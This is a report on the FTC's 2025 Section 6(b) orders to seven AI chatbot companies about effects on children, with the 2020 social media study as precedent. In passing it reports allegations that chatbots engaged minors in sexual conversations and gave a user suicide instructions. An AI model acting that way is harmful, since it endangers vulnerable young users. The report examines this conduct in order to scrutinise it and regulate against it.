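# The FTC's 2025 orders on AI companion chatbots and their social media precedent

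## What a Section 6(b) order is and what the FTC can do with it

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to report on how their AI chatbots affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC's announcement focused on companion chatbots, which use generative AI to talk with users as a friend or confidant would, and which young people in particular may come to trust. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it require companies to answer questions in writing for a study. It had used the same power on nine social media and video streaming companies five years earlier.

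The FTC enforces consumer protection and antitrust law in nearly every part of the US economy, though it lists exceptions that include banks, insurance companies and nonprofits. If its commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can bring a complaint before an administrative judge or go to federal court. The agency also researches industries, publishes reports and recommends legislation to Congress. A Section 6(b) study is part of this research, but it is less separate from enforcement than the word "study" suggests.

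### From resolution to staff report

Section 6(b), codified at 15 U.S.C. § 46(b), dates from the 1914 act that created the FTC. It lets the agency require a company to file reports or answer specific questions in writing about its "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and its relations with other companies and people. The FTC does not need to suspect the company of wrongdoing. It chooses the form of the answers, sets a reasonable deadline and may require an oath.

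The process starts when the commissioners adopt a resolution. For the chatbot study, this was the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process*, dated September 10, 2025. The commissioners cited media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately checking for, monitoring and reducing the risks to children's safety and privacy. They had no findings of their own to cite. The resolution directed staff to use "any and all compulsory process" available for the inquiry, meaning legal demands that recipients must obey. The vote to issue the orders was 3-0.

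April Tabor, the FTC's secretary, then sent each company an order with a covering letter. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days from the date of service to file its answer, called a special report.

Companies could negotiate the scope of their answers with FTC staff. The order (Tabor, 2025) asked each company for a call with staff by September 25 to discuss timing and format. Within 14 days of service, each company also had to tell staff whether it held all the requested information and, for each question it could not answer fully, who had the missing information. A company that thought a question was too broad could propose narrowing the question or a definition, as long as the FTC still got what it needed. The published order therefore shows what the FTC first asked for, and a company may have ended up answering less.

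A company official who prepared the special report, or supervised its preparation, has to swear to it. If the company cannot answer in full, it provides what it has and explains what is missing. It must list in a log any document it withholds on grounds such as legal privilege. If the company has already given the FTC the same information in another matter, it tells FTC staff where to find it.

Finally, Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish parts of the information when doing so is in the public interest, and send Congress reports that recommend new laws. The FTC usually publishes a staff report, in which its employees describe what they found and what they think should change. The FTC (2025) gives the example of a 2016 report on patent assertion entities, which are firms that earn money by acquiring and enforcing patents. A staff report is not legally binding, so the FTC still needs an order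 or an injunction to bind a company, or a rule to bind an industry, and making a rule is slow and involves hearings. Section 6 doesn't require the FTC to publish a report or set a deadline for one. The social media study began in 2020, and its report came out in 2024.

### If a company does not comply

A company that objects to an order can petition to limit or quash it, and the full Commission rules on the request. Under FTC regulations, the petition and the ruling go on the public record, so a company that files a petition gives up some of the privacy it would have had in negotiating with staff.

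A company that fails to file receives a notice of default. If it still has not filed thirty days later, it owes the government a penalty for each further day. Congress set the penalty at $100 a day in Section 10 of the act (15 U.S.C. § 50). The inflation-adjusted maximum is $698 a day, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). At that rate, a year of penalties would total about $255,000, a negligible amount for a company the size of Alphabet or Meta.

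The stronger pressure comes from the courts and criminal law. The FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance, and anyone who then disobeys the court commits an offense that carries a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum prison term for a willful false statement in a required report is three years. The fines are as trivial as the daily forfeiture, but the threat of prison is serious, especially for the official who has to swear to the report.

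### What the public gets to see

The chatbot orders require companies to provide commercially sensitive information, such as each product's monthly revenue and profit. Section 6(f) bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets, or commercial and financial information that is privileged or confidential. The FTC's rules list costs, some sales statistics and manufacturing processes as examples of protected information.

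If the FTC concludes that a document a company marked confidential contains no trade secret or confidential business information, Section 21 of the act (15 U.S.C. § 57b-2) requires the agency to notify the company in writing at least ten days before releasing the document. The company can ask a federal court to block the release during that time, and if it applies for a stay, the FTC must wait for the court's ruling. An FTC employee who makes information public without the agency's authority commits a crime.

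Section 21(d) still expressly allows the FTC to publish a study's results, provided that it does not reveal trade secrets or confidential business information. The FTC promises in the order to report such information "on an aggregate or anonymous basis". In a future chatbot report, it might therefore state that most of the companies had tested a safety feature and that some had rejected it, without naming any of them. This anonymity is a serious limitation for a parent choosing between products or a lawyer trying to prove what one company knew.

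The FTC's promise of confidentiality covers only confidential or privileged material. The FTC can still quote a company's published terms of service under the company's name, for instance. The promise mainly protects against disclosure to the public. Congressional committees can obtain the company's answers, though the FTC must notify the company when they request material that the company has marked confidential. Federal and state law enforcement agencies can also obtain the answers once an official certifies that the agency will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement.

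### Studies, investigations and the route between them

When the FTC suspects a company of cheating or harming consumers, it normally uses a civil investigative demand instead of a 6(b) order. The demand is a form of subpoena, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) it is the only compulsory process the FTC may use to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The agency can use it to demand documents, physical objects and oral testimony as well as written answers. Section 6(b) refers only to reports and written answers, although the FTC also told the seven chatbot companies to produce supporting documents. Recipients must comply with either one, and can challenge either with the same kind of petition.

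Studies and investigations differ in purpose, and this difference has some legal consequences. If the FTC compels documents or testimony in an investigation meant partly to find out whether someone has broken the law, outsiders generally cannot examine that material without the consent of whoever produced it. Information from a pure study counts as confidential under Section 21 only if the company marks it so, though the ban on publishing trade secrets and confidential business information applies regardless. The FTC announced the chatbot study in a press release that named all seven recipients, but it ordinarily keeps investigations private. One exception is the investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that became public in September 2026, which CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

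The FTC can use what it learns in a 6(b) study to bring a case. The agency describes these studies as ones "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", but that phrase explains why it asks the questions and doesn't limit how it can use the answers. Under Section 21(d)(1)(C), the rules on material that a company has marked confidential do not prevent the FTC from disclosing relevant and material information in its own adjudications or in court cases to which it is a party. A company's sworn answer can therefore become evidence against that company. The exception does not cover a lawsuit between a family and a chatbot maker, because the FTC is not a party to it.

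Section 6 restricts the FTC's use of "line-of-business" data, which the agency once collected from companies about their separate product lines, to "only for statistical purposes". Congress did not put that limit on other special reports, which also suggests that the FTC may use them for more than statistics.

Even so, a case built directly on study answers is probably not the most likely outcome. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, supported the chatbot study and agreed that it served no specific law enforcement purpose. Meador added that the Commission should not hesitate to act if facts "developed through subsequent and appropriately targeted law enforcement inquiries" showed a violation. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also wrote that Section 6(b) helps the agency to approach its enforcement work "in an informed manner". On this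 account, a study supplies leads, and a staff report does not itself establish a violation. If staff notice a possible violation in a company's special report, the FTC opens an investigation and sends civil investigative demands. A complaint follows only if the commissioners find reason to believe that the company has broken the law.

### The law that an enforcement case would rest on

Most FTC consumer protection cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC needs to prove either unfairness or deception, not both.

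To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial harm, that they cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For example, a company's own tests might show that its chatbot coaches teenagers in dangerous dieting, and the company might release it anyway without a cheap filter that would have prevented this. The FTC would argue that the injury is serious and that families could not have foreseen it. The company might reply that parents could have turned the feature off, or that the chatbot greatly helps lonely users, and the FTC would have to answer both points.

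A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means, roughly, that it could affect the consumer's decision. A simple example is a company that advertises its chatbot as "tested by child psychologists" when no psychologist has seen it. Deception is often the easier charge to prove, because the FTC can compare what the company told the public with what it did and need not prove that the chatbot injured anyone.

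The third body of law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It applies to online services aimed at children and to operators who actually know that a user is under 13. A cartoon-character chatbot for eight-year-olds would violate it if it stored their names and voice recordings without asking their parents. In September 2025, AdExchanger reported, the FTC announced a $10 million COPPA settlement with Disney over allegations that the company had improperly collected data from young viewers of its YouTube videos.

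COPPA has two limits that affect chatbot cases. It regulates data, so a chatbot does not violate it by giving a ten-year-old dangerous advice. It also covers only children under 13. The FTC's chatbot orders use the same age limit, defining "Child" as someone under 13 and "Teen" as someone from 13 to 17. If a company sells advertisers what a fourteen-year-old confided to its companion chatbot, the FTC has to rely on Section 5 and show that the company misled its users or caused them substantial injury. Violations of the COPPA rule carry civil penalties of up to $53,088 each, but for a first violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, with penalties if the company disobeys it.

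## The 2020 social media study and its 2024 report

On December 14, 2020, the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to Amazon (which owns the live-streaming site Twitch), ByteDance (which owns TikTok), Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. The commissioners had voted 4-1 to issue the orders. FTC staff published their report on September 19, 2024, after all five commissioners voted to release it, though two objected to much of what staff recommended. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025 and later launched the chatbot study.

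### What the FTC asked, and why

The nine orders were identical and contained 53 requests, which Gonzalez, Rhee and Herzog listed by topic in *FTC Seeks Information Regarding Companies’ Data Collection, Use, and Advertising Practices*. Each company had to describe the top 1,000 "user attributes" it tracked (facts or guesses about a person, such as age, language or interests). It also had to explain how it used algorithms and whether it tested them for bias, and hand over business plans and board presentations. Other requests covered how the company increased "user engagement" (how often, how long and in what way people use a service) and whether it had systems to identify children and teenagers. The FTC also asked whether companies gave Americans the privacy rights they had to give Europeans under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

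The FTC limited the study to nine companies to save time, because an agency that puts identical questions to ten or more recipients must first publish two notices and get approval from the White House budget office. For the same reason, it told the companies not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, so staff sometimes lacked complete information about a service that a sister company ran.

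Three of the four commissioners in the majority, who came from both parties, explained their votes in a joint statement. Rohit Chopra, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Christine Wilson found it alarming that "we still know so little about companies that know so much about ...". They wanted to learn what financial incentives drive the companies, how they target families, and whether Americans were "being subjected to social engineering experiments".

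Commissioner Noah Phillips voted against the orders. Gonzalez and colleagues reported that he called them "an undisciplined foray into a wide variety of topics", some barely related to the study's stated focus, and thought the nine businesses were too different to examine together. The long wait for a report gives this objection some support, though the companies seem to share the blame for the delay. In the preface to the FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), Samuel Levine, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, complained of "limited, incomplete, or unhelpful responses" from many of the companies, and of "stonewalling" when staff asked for a full list of the data they collected. He wrote that staff eventually got enough information because the FTC could threaten to take the companies to court.

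### A snapshot of 2019 and 2020

The companies' answers described their practices from January 1, 2019, to December 31, 2020. This period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people used social media more than before. By the time the report was published in 2024, Twitter had a new owner and a new name, and Apple had begun requiring apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users. Staff therefore wrote many findings in the past tense, but noted that this did not mean a company had stopped the practice.

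Staff also left out the companies' names when describing their answers, because of the confidentiality rules on special reports. They usually wrote "most", "several" or "a few" instead of giving a number, and warned that a finding might not apply to every company. One company recorded what users typed inside its app, which it said helped it detect fraud and security incidents, but readers cannot tell which company it was. Readers also cannot tell whether the company with the loosest rules on sharing data had the most teenage users. Some companies appeared to collect only what they needed to run their services, but they get no public credit for it.

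### What staff found about data, advertising and algorithms

The services each collected between five and 135 "user metrics", with an average of 28. These measure what a person does on a service, such as how many accounts they follow, and most companies counted the messages each user sent or received. At least one service collected no user attributes, while some companies could not say how many they collected. A few interest categories were revealing, such as "newlyweds" and "divorce support". Most of the companies that sold advertising also bought data, such as household income, from brokers and other outside sources.

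Companies that got attributes from outside sources were worse at listing what they held. Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, inferred that the companies most willing to amass private data "seemed to be the least capable of protecting it". His inference goes a little beyond the evidence, since a company can secure a database without being able to itemize it. But it is hard to see how a company could correct or delete data on request if it cannot find it.

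No company gave FTC staff a complete list of the outside parties with which it shared personal information, and some said they could not make one. None described auditing whether recipients obeyed the limits in their contracts. Most companies claimed to have a written policy on keeping and deleting data, but only about half of those could produce one specifically on the subject. A common rule was to keep data for as long as there was a "business purpose", which could mean forever. When a user asked for deletion, some companies removed the identifying details and kept the rest.

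All nine companies also operated in Europe, yet only a few gave Americans all the protections they gave Europeans. Every company let US users see their data and most let them delete it, but very few let them correct it. This is some of the best evidence in the study because the companies had already built the tools for Europeans.

Most of the companies' revenue from these services came from advertising, and staff explained how one common form of targeting works. Suppose a pharmacy wants to advertise on a social network. It installs a pixel, a small piece of the network's code, in its website or app. When someone searches there for a drug, the pixel sends this information to the network, which can then show that person the pharmacy's ads. The network can also find a "lookalike audience" of people with similar traits. The person searching may not know the network is involved. Many companies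 said they banned targeting by sensitive categories such as religion or sexual orientation, but they disagreed about which categories were sensitive.

The companies used the same data in automated systems that recommended posts, ranked search results and inferred users' personal details. Users had little say in this, and people without accounts had none. The companies tested these systems inconsistently and, in staff's view, inadequately. Staff also warned that systems built to maximize engagement may promote harmful content, such as dangerous online challenges, and may damage young people's mental health. They relied on published research, including work by the Surgeon General, for the mental health claim. The special reports were much weaker evidence of effects on users than of the companies' practices.

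ITIF's *The FTC’s Social Media Data Practices Report Is a House of Cards* (2024) rejected the report's whole account. The claims it called false included one that most of the sites secretly share user data with advertisers to fund free services. FTC staff's finding was narrower. Companies most often named service providers, app developers and law enforcement as outside recipients of data, and "several" reported sharing data for advertising, marketing or measurement.

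### Children, teenagers and the reward for not looking

Almost all the companies let teenagers open accounts without restrictions and collected data from them just as they did from adults. According to Bedoya, only about half of these companies added any protections for teenagers. No company treated the data of a known 13-to-17-year-old differently when sharing it, so any protection a child had "disappeared the moment that Child turned thirteen", as FTC staff put it. Most companies either refused a parent's request to delete a teenager's data or required it to come through the teenager's own account.

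Most companies said they had no users under 13 because their terms did not allow children to open accounts. Staff saw this as an apparent attempt to avoid liability under COPPA, since children do use these services.

Bedoya pointed out that several companies used algorithms or outside analyses to estimate users' ages, but some would only estimate ages above 13. These companies told the FTC that they could detect that a user was 13 or 14, but not that a user was under 13. Bedoya suggested that they weren't finding younger users because they weren't looking for them.

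COPPA's "actual knowledge" test, which determines whether a service for the general public needs a parent's consent, probably explains this. FTC guidance lets such a service ask for a date of birth and rely on the answer, even if it is false. If the company later determines that the user is a child, it must notify the parents and get their consent.

If an eleven-year-old enters a false birth year, a company whose software sorts users only into age bands from 13 upward will file the child under "13 to 14", show ads and keep collecting data. A competitor whose software can also return "under 13" will have a record suggesting that the user is a child. It may then have to find a parent or close the account, and if it does neither, the record could become evidence against it. The competitor therefore faces more legal risk because it has done more to protect children.

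In some cases the explanation may be more innocent. Software trained on the ages users give has few examples of children under 13, because the services turn away users who give those ages, so it may have trouble recognizing them. But a few companies told FTC staff that some of their services had systems to identify children automatically, so this was possible even in 2020. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought it worth finding out whether companies could use their existing tools to identify younger children, and how much the tools had improved since.

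Staff argued that a company could not escape COPPA by "willfully ignoring" the children on its service. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, doubted that the statute reaches that far. Ferguson reasoned that an age estimated from data is a probability, which ordinary people would not call "actual knowledge", especially when the user has claimed to be older. If an estimate counts as knowledge, companies have a reason not to make one, unless the FTC can also prove willful blindness. If it does not count, companies can estimate ages safely, but they can also ignore the results. Ferguson wanted Congress to change the law so that children's privacy rests on "more than an unverified birthdate".

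### The recommendations and the two partial dissents

FTC staff asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law and for legislation to protect teenagers, whom COPPA does not cover. They recommended that companies collect and share less data, delete it when they no longer need it, and keep sensitive information out of ad tracking. They also recommended that companies give users control over the data that automated systems use and test those systems more rigorously. Staff said companies should treat COPPA as the minimum standard for children and give teenagers more privacy protection than adults.

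The two Republican commissioners dissented but accepted parts of this. Ferguson wrote of an "online privacy crisis", found the scale of data collection alarming and supported a federal privacy law. Holyoak praised staff's descriptive work and singled out the findings on children, teenagers, deletion and transfers of data abroad. Both thought the public should see the report.

They disagreed with staff about three other matters, starting with advertising. Staff had written that ads based on sensitive categories can be "extremely harmful", for instance when an ad reveals a pregnancy before the woman has told her family. Ferguson answered that the law does not normally compensate people for such distress, and that no one could draw a sensible line between permitted and forbidden emotional reactions. He added that targeted ads pay for free services and help small companies find customers. He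 limited this defense to adults, and called targeted advertising to children and teenagers "another matter entirely".

Ferguson was right that staff did not explain how to decide which categories are sensitive. He also said that they had given no examples of unlawful discrimination, but a footnote in their report cited the US housing department's 2019 case against Facebook over housing ads. Ferguson wanted lawmakers to regulate data collection instead of the ads, yet he objected that limiting collection to what a service needs would in effect abolish targeted advertising. He and staff therefore disagreed mainly about how much collection to allow.

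The second dispute concerned algorithms and AI. Staff saw a danger in systems that favor whatever keeps people engaged, and wanted stricter testing and federal legislation. Ferguson replied that competition is meant to give consumers what they want, and that platforms that promoted "quality" content had used the idea to suppress political speech. He argued that existing laws already applied to AI, and that comprehensive regulation of a technology nobody yet understood "would be foolish". But he also wrote that heavy use of social media had damaged the health of "huge swaths of American teenagers". His remedy was to give parents more control, such as time limits and the right to see a child's messages. Holyoak shared his worry about speech, but was "deeply sympathetic" to protecting young people from clearly harmful content, such as material that promotes self-harm.

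Finally, both commissioners objected to staff telling companies what they "should" do. Staff had added a footnote saying they did not mean to imply that ignoring their advice would violate Section 5. Ferguson thought this made no difference, because companies will take advice from an agency that can sue them as a threat, and he called the practice "bureaucratic bullying". Holyoak pointed out that some of the companies, including Facebook and Twitter, were already under FTC orders and so had a strong reason to comply. Venable's *Amid Pushback, the FTC Issues Anticipated Report on Data Practices* (2024) did read the findings as a sign of topics the FTC might take up. Still, an agency that studies an industry for four years will have views about what the industry should do differently, and Congress can hardly judge a proposed law without hearing them. Holyoak suggested addressing such advice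 only to lawmakers.

Holyoak also thought staff had not weighed the drawbacks of their proposals. According to JD Supra's *FTC Report highlights agency’s competition concerns related to data collection and usage*, one concern was that new privacy duties would hurt smaller firms, which are less able to afford compliance. That would be counterproductive, since staff blamed weak competition for some of the privacy problems.

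### What followed the report

The most concrete change came four months later, on January 16, 2025, when the commissioners voted 5-0 to amend the COPPA rule. The amendments took effect that June, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of them. Companies now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Companies also may not keep children's data indefinitely. The rule's definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints.

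These changes match several of staff's complaints, but the report did not prompt them. The advocacy group Fairplay (2024) and 30 other organizations had filed comments in the FTC's review of the rule in 2019, before the FTC issued the orders. The FTC published its proposed amendments in January 2024, eight months before the report, and staff described them in the report as already under way. The companies' answers may have influenced the proposals, since staff had been reading them for years, but that is a guess. The final rule kept the "actual knowledge" test and the age limit of 13 because both come from the statute, so companies still have a reason to avoid finding out which users are under 13.

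There is even less evidence that the report led to enforcement. The Justice Department sued TikTok over children's privacy in August 2024, a month before the report came out. Disney settled its COPPA case a year after the report, but it was not among the nine companies studied, although YouTube was. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty in 2022, while the study was still running, for using account security data to target ads. Staff cited that case as background and did not present it as a product of the study.

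Holyoak had suspected that the recommendations were partly meant to support a broad FTC rule on commercial surveillance. The agency had sought comments on such a rule in 2022 but had not proposed one by the time Ferguson took over. Congress did not act on the main recommendation either. A House committee had approved a comprehensive privacy bill by 53-2 in 2022, as Ferguson noted, but the full House never voted on it. At the end of 2025, the United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law, and COPPA still did not cover teenagers.

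## What the 2025 orders ask of seven chatbot companies

The FTC announced the chatbot study on September 11, 2025, a day after its commissioners adopted the resolution that authorized it. The order contains 23 numbered items, most with several parts. The questions generally cover the period since January 1, 2022, about eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For some subjects, including age checks and internal research, the FTC set no time limit.

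### Seven companies in six corporate groups

The seven recipients belong to six corporate groups because Meta owns Instagram. *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025) lists six companies and names Meta as Instagram's parent. The FTC did not say why it sent Instagram a separate order. But it told the companies, as it had in 2020, not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, so an order to Meta alone might have missed records that only Instagram held.

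Four of the six corporate groups have a link to the 2020 study. Snap and Meta (called Facebook in 2020) received orders both times. Alphabet owns YouTube, which also received an order in 2020. X.AI did not exist in 2020, but Elon Musk announced in March 2025 that it had acquired X, formerly Twitter, which had answered a 2020 order. OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, were new to these studies.

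A week before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the FTC would seek information about the nine largest consumer chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC to Question Tech Companies About Risks Around AI-Powered Chatbots*. Ferguson later told MLex (2026) that the agency had picked the firms "very selectively" because it "didn't want this thing to last forever". The makers of some smaller companion apps did not receive orders. They include the maker of Nomi, a chatbot that had told a user how to kill himself. Meador cited a news story about Nomi.

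### Why the commissioners wanted the study

The commissioners gave their shared reasons in the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*. They wanted to give AI room to develop, but considered consumer protection most necessary for vulnerable people "such as children and the elderly". They worried that a chatbot might tell a child how to do something violent or illegal, or draw a minor into obscene role-play. They also thought children might tell a trusted chatbot sensitive information that the company could then sell. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson likewise paired protecting children with keeping the United States a world leader in AI.

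Holyoak had been encouraging the FTC to do such a study, and cited her speeches from April and June 2025. She was concerned by reports that employees might have warned their companies about releasing chatbots without enough protection for young users. As examples, she cited Wall Street Journal and Washington Post articles about chatbots that had sexual conversations with teenagers.

Meador began with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier over his suicide. He also cited news reports that Meta's internal guidance had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In his view, familiar internet platforms have known risks and offer parental controls, while chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation and physical harm are a threat "of a wholly new order". This is generous to the older platforms, since FTC staff had found a year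 earlier that very few gave the parents of teenagers any rights. Meador was more careful about the chatbots, saying it was far from clear whether and why AI models were behaving as alleged.

The articles and the lawsuit describe particular conversations, and some of the details are still only alleged. They give little evidence of how often such conversations happen, which the companies are much better placed to know.

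### A definition that includes ChatGPT

In the resolution, the commissioners described AI companions as simulating both human-like communication and "interpersonal relationships". The definition in the FTC's order covers any generative AI program, on a website, app or device, that "can simulate human-like communication" with a user, and does not mention relationships. Its examples include emotional support and entertainment, but also educational and professional advice.

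ChatGPT fits the definition because it is a generative AI program that people reach through a website or an app, it converses in ordinary language, and it gives advice about schoolwork and jobs. The definition applies whether or not OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a companion or a particular user treats it as one. Even a tutoring program that discussed only algebra would fit.

California's legislature passed a narrower definition on the day of the FTC's announcement. The bill, SB 243, has since become law. According to DLA Piper (2025), it covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It probably wouldn't cover the algebra tutor, but it might cover general assistants, because many people enjoy their company.

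The FTC's broad definition makes sense for a study of harm to teenagers. Raine confided in a general assistant, and a study limited to products marketed as companions would have missed his case. But the FTC asked for usage by product and age group, not by purpose, so the figures will combine students who want help with an essay and students who confide in a chatbot every night.

### Revenue, engagement and the heaviest users

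Under Item 7, a company must describe every current or planned source of revenue for each product, including subscriptions, advertising and the sale of user data. If it has linked revenue to the time people spend with its chatbot, it must explain the link and provide the related research. It must also report each product's monthly revenue by age group, which would let the FTC calculate how much comes from teenagers.

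The FTC also asks how the companies planned to get people to chat longer or more often, and which features had that effect, intended or not. The companies must provide investor presentations that contain such plans. Those that offer characters, meaning personas that users can talk to, must list the 100 most popular ones each year for every age group, with separate rankings by number of users, frequency of chats and length of chats.

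Item 8 requires each company to report monthly figures on use, again by age group. The company must give the number of daily and monthly users, as well as the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of measures such as chat sessions per day, minutes per session, and total minutes per day and per month. The median is the middle value when users are ranked from lightest to heaviest, and a user at the 95th percentile spends more time than about 95 percent of users.

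The FTC does not explain why it wants percentiles, but an invented example makes the reason clear. Suppose a chatbot has 20 teenage users, of whom 18 chat for 10 minutes a day and two chat for five hours. The average is 39 minutes, which sounds moderate but doesn't match any teenager's actual use. The median and the 75th percentile are both 10 minutes, but the 95th percentile is 300 minutes. If all 20 teenagers instead chatted for 39 minutes a day, the average would be the same, but all three percentiles would be 39 minutes.

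Percentiles can still miss a very small group of heavy users. If 3 percent of a chatbot's million teenage users chatted for five hours a day, those 30,000 teenagers would all be above the 95th percentile, so that figure would not show how long they chatted. Heavy use also doesn't prove harm, so staff would need to compare these figures with complaints and research.

### Sexual content, safety tests and age checks

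Under item 10, the only one devoted to a particular kind of content, companies must explain how they decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, how they trained their chatbots to handle them, and how these decisions affected what minors received. They must also provide statistics on how common sexual outputs are in each age group. Any written guidance like that reported at Meta would be an obvious document to submit.

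Meador's statement began with a suicide, but the FTC included no separate question about suicide or self-harm. Both come under "negative impact", which the order defines as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a chatbot's outputs, use, design or software. However, a company that never counted conversations about suicide may have few figures to report. The FTC partly allowed for this by also asking about "common complaint topics", the ten subjects users complain about most, excluding technical glitches and anything the company already treats as a negative impact. A company therefore has to report a frequent complaint even if it never classified the problem as harmful.

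Items 11 to 14 cover testing before and after release. Companies must describe how they trained their chatbots and how they red-teamed them (deliberately tried to make them misbehave). They must give the standards that each version had to meet and the job title of whoever approved its release. They must also list the safety measures they considered or tested, such as filters, time limits and parental controls, and explain why they rejected any of them. For example, a company that tested a one-hour limit for teenagers and dropped it because subscriptions fell would have to report both the test and the reason.

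The same applies to measures that a company tried or removed after release. Ortutay reported that, days before the orders, OpenAI and Meta had announced changes to how their chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. The FTC wants the date of each material change and the reason for it, so both companies should have to explain why they made theirs.

Item 16 covers age checks. Companies must describe every method they have used or considered for verifying or estimating age, and explain why they rejected any of them. The FTC also asks what happens when a user types something that suggests they are a child. This matters more for chatbots than for many other services, because a child who entered a false birth year may later reveal their age by asking for help with fourth-grade homework. In 2024, Holyoak wanted to know whether social media companies could use their existing tools to find younger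 children. The answers to item 16 may settle the same question for chatbot companies.

### Complaints, internal research and personal data

Much of the order requires only documents "sufficient to show" a company's answer, which gives the company some choice in what to produce. Item 17, however, requires all complaints on a long list of subjects, with identifying details removed, and all documents about concerns that employees or contractors raised over negative impacts, safety measures or the handling of personal data. The company must include its own analysis and any response it considered. This request closely matches Holyoak's worry about ignored warnings. It could also produce some of the most informative material in the study, since an employee's email is less likely than an official answer to have been reviewed by the legal department.

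Companies must also report how many complaints they received each month, by topic and age group, and how many they escalated, investigated or resolved. But a service with an easy reporting button may receive more complaints than a more harmful one whose complaint form is hard to find.

Under item 19, each company must submit all research on a possible relationship between its chatbot and any negative impact or the amount of time people spend on it. This includes A/B tests, which compare how two groups of users respond to different versions of a product, and outside studies that the company knows about and has accessed. The company must give the number and ages of the people studied, the method and the findings. Under item 20, it must state whether each parental control or similar setting was on by default and how many people opted in.

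In item 22, the FTC treats conversations as personal information, along with names, locations and health data. Companies must describe any summaries or inferences they draw from chats, who can see them, how long they keep them and whether they sell them. They must also say how long they store a chat after a user asks them to delete it. This has become pressing for Character.AI users because a bidder in its bankruptcy offered $10 million for a package that includes their chat histories, according to Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

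### How the orders compare with those of 2020

The 2020 orders had 53 requests, more than twice as many as the 2025 orders, and covered more subjects. *FTC 6(b) Orders Start a Broad Investigation of Privacy Practices*, by the law firm Wiley, lists content moderation and competition with other services among those subjects. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2020) also mentions questions about what inaccurate information cost users.

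| | 2020 orders | 2025 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Nine social media and video streaming companies | Seven chatbot companies in six corporate groups |
| Subject | Data practices, advertising, algorithms, engagement, content moderation and business strategy | Revenue, engagement, design, safety testing, public claims and data practices of companion chatbots |
| Treatment of age | Policies for children and teenagers, and systems to identify them | Use, revenue and complaints by age group, and age checks used or rejected |
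| Evidence of harm | Effects of company practices on children and teenagers, and costs of inaccurate information | Safety tests, harmful outputs, complaints, employee concerns and internal research |
| Data | Personal and demographic information that companies collected, used or inferred | Similar information, plus conversations and what companies infer from them |

Phillips objected that one request in the 2020 orders covered "all Documents" about a company's strategies, including budgets and plans to cut costs, which he thought belonged in an antitrust investigation. The 2025 request for business plans is narrower and mostly concerns revenue and engagement. He also warned in 2020 that each company would negotiate its own version of the questions, leaving staff unable to compare the answers. That could happen again, particularly because the seven companies range from a specialist in fictional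 characters to the maker of a general assistant.

The FTC used the same power for both studies, and in both announcements it said it wanted to learn about effects on children and teenagers. It did not mention the 2020 study in the resolution, order or announcement for the chatbot study. The claim that the chatbot study continues the earlier one is therefore an inference from similar questions about engagement, age and data. The inference is reasonable, especially since Ferguson and Holyoak had both written at length about the 2024 report. But the news stories that the commissioners cited are a simpler explanation for most of the questions about safety testing.

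### Progress and the expected report

The companies' answers were due around the end of October 2025. On November 10, Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to receive them, according to *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy* (Hughes, 2025). In June 2026 he told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving. He expected to publish the report "sometime next year", meaning 2027, and hoped it would help Congress and state legislatures. Ferguson described the companies much more favorably than Samuel Levine, who complained of stonewalling in the social media study, but Levine spoke after that study had ended.

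Ferguson also said that the FTC usually takes about five years to complete a 6(b) study, which looks too high. The social media study took three years and nine months. The FTC announced its study of patent assertion entities in September 2013 and published the report in 2016. Its study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers took just under a year, from orders in January 2024 to a staff report on January 17, 2025 (FTC, 2025). That same month, the FTC also published preliminary findings on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices, six months after ordering companies to provide information. Because they were preliminary, they are weaker evidence of how long a full study takes.

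An older example suggests that a study can be quick even when it needs the approval required for ten or more recipients. According to Phillips's dissent, the FTC published its first notice in August 1999 for a study of violent entertainment marketed to children, and released the report in September 2000. None of these studies took five years, though they are only a few, and Ferguson may have had slower ones in mind.

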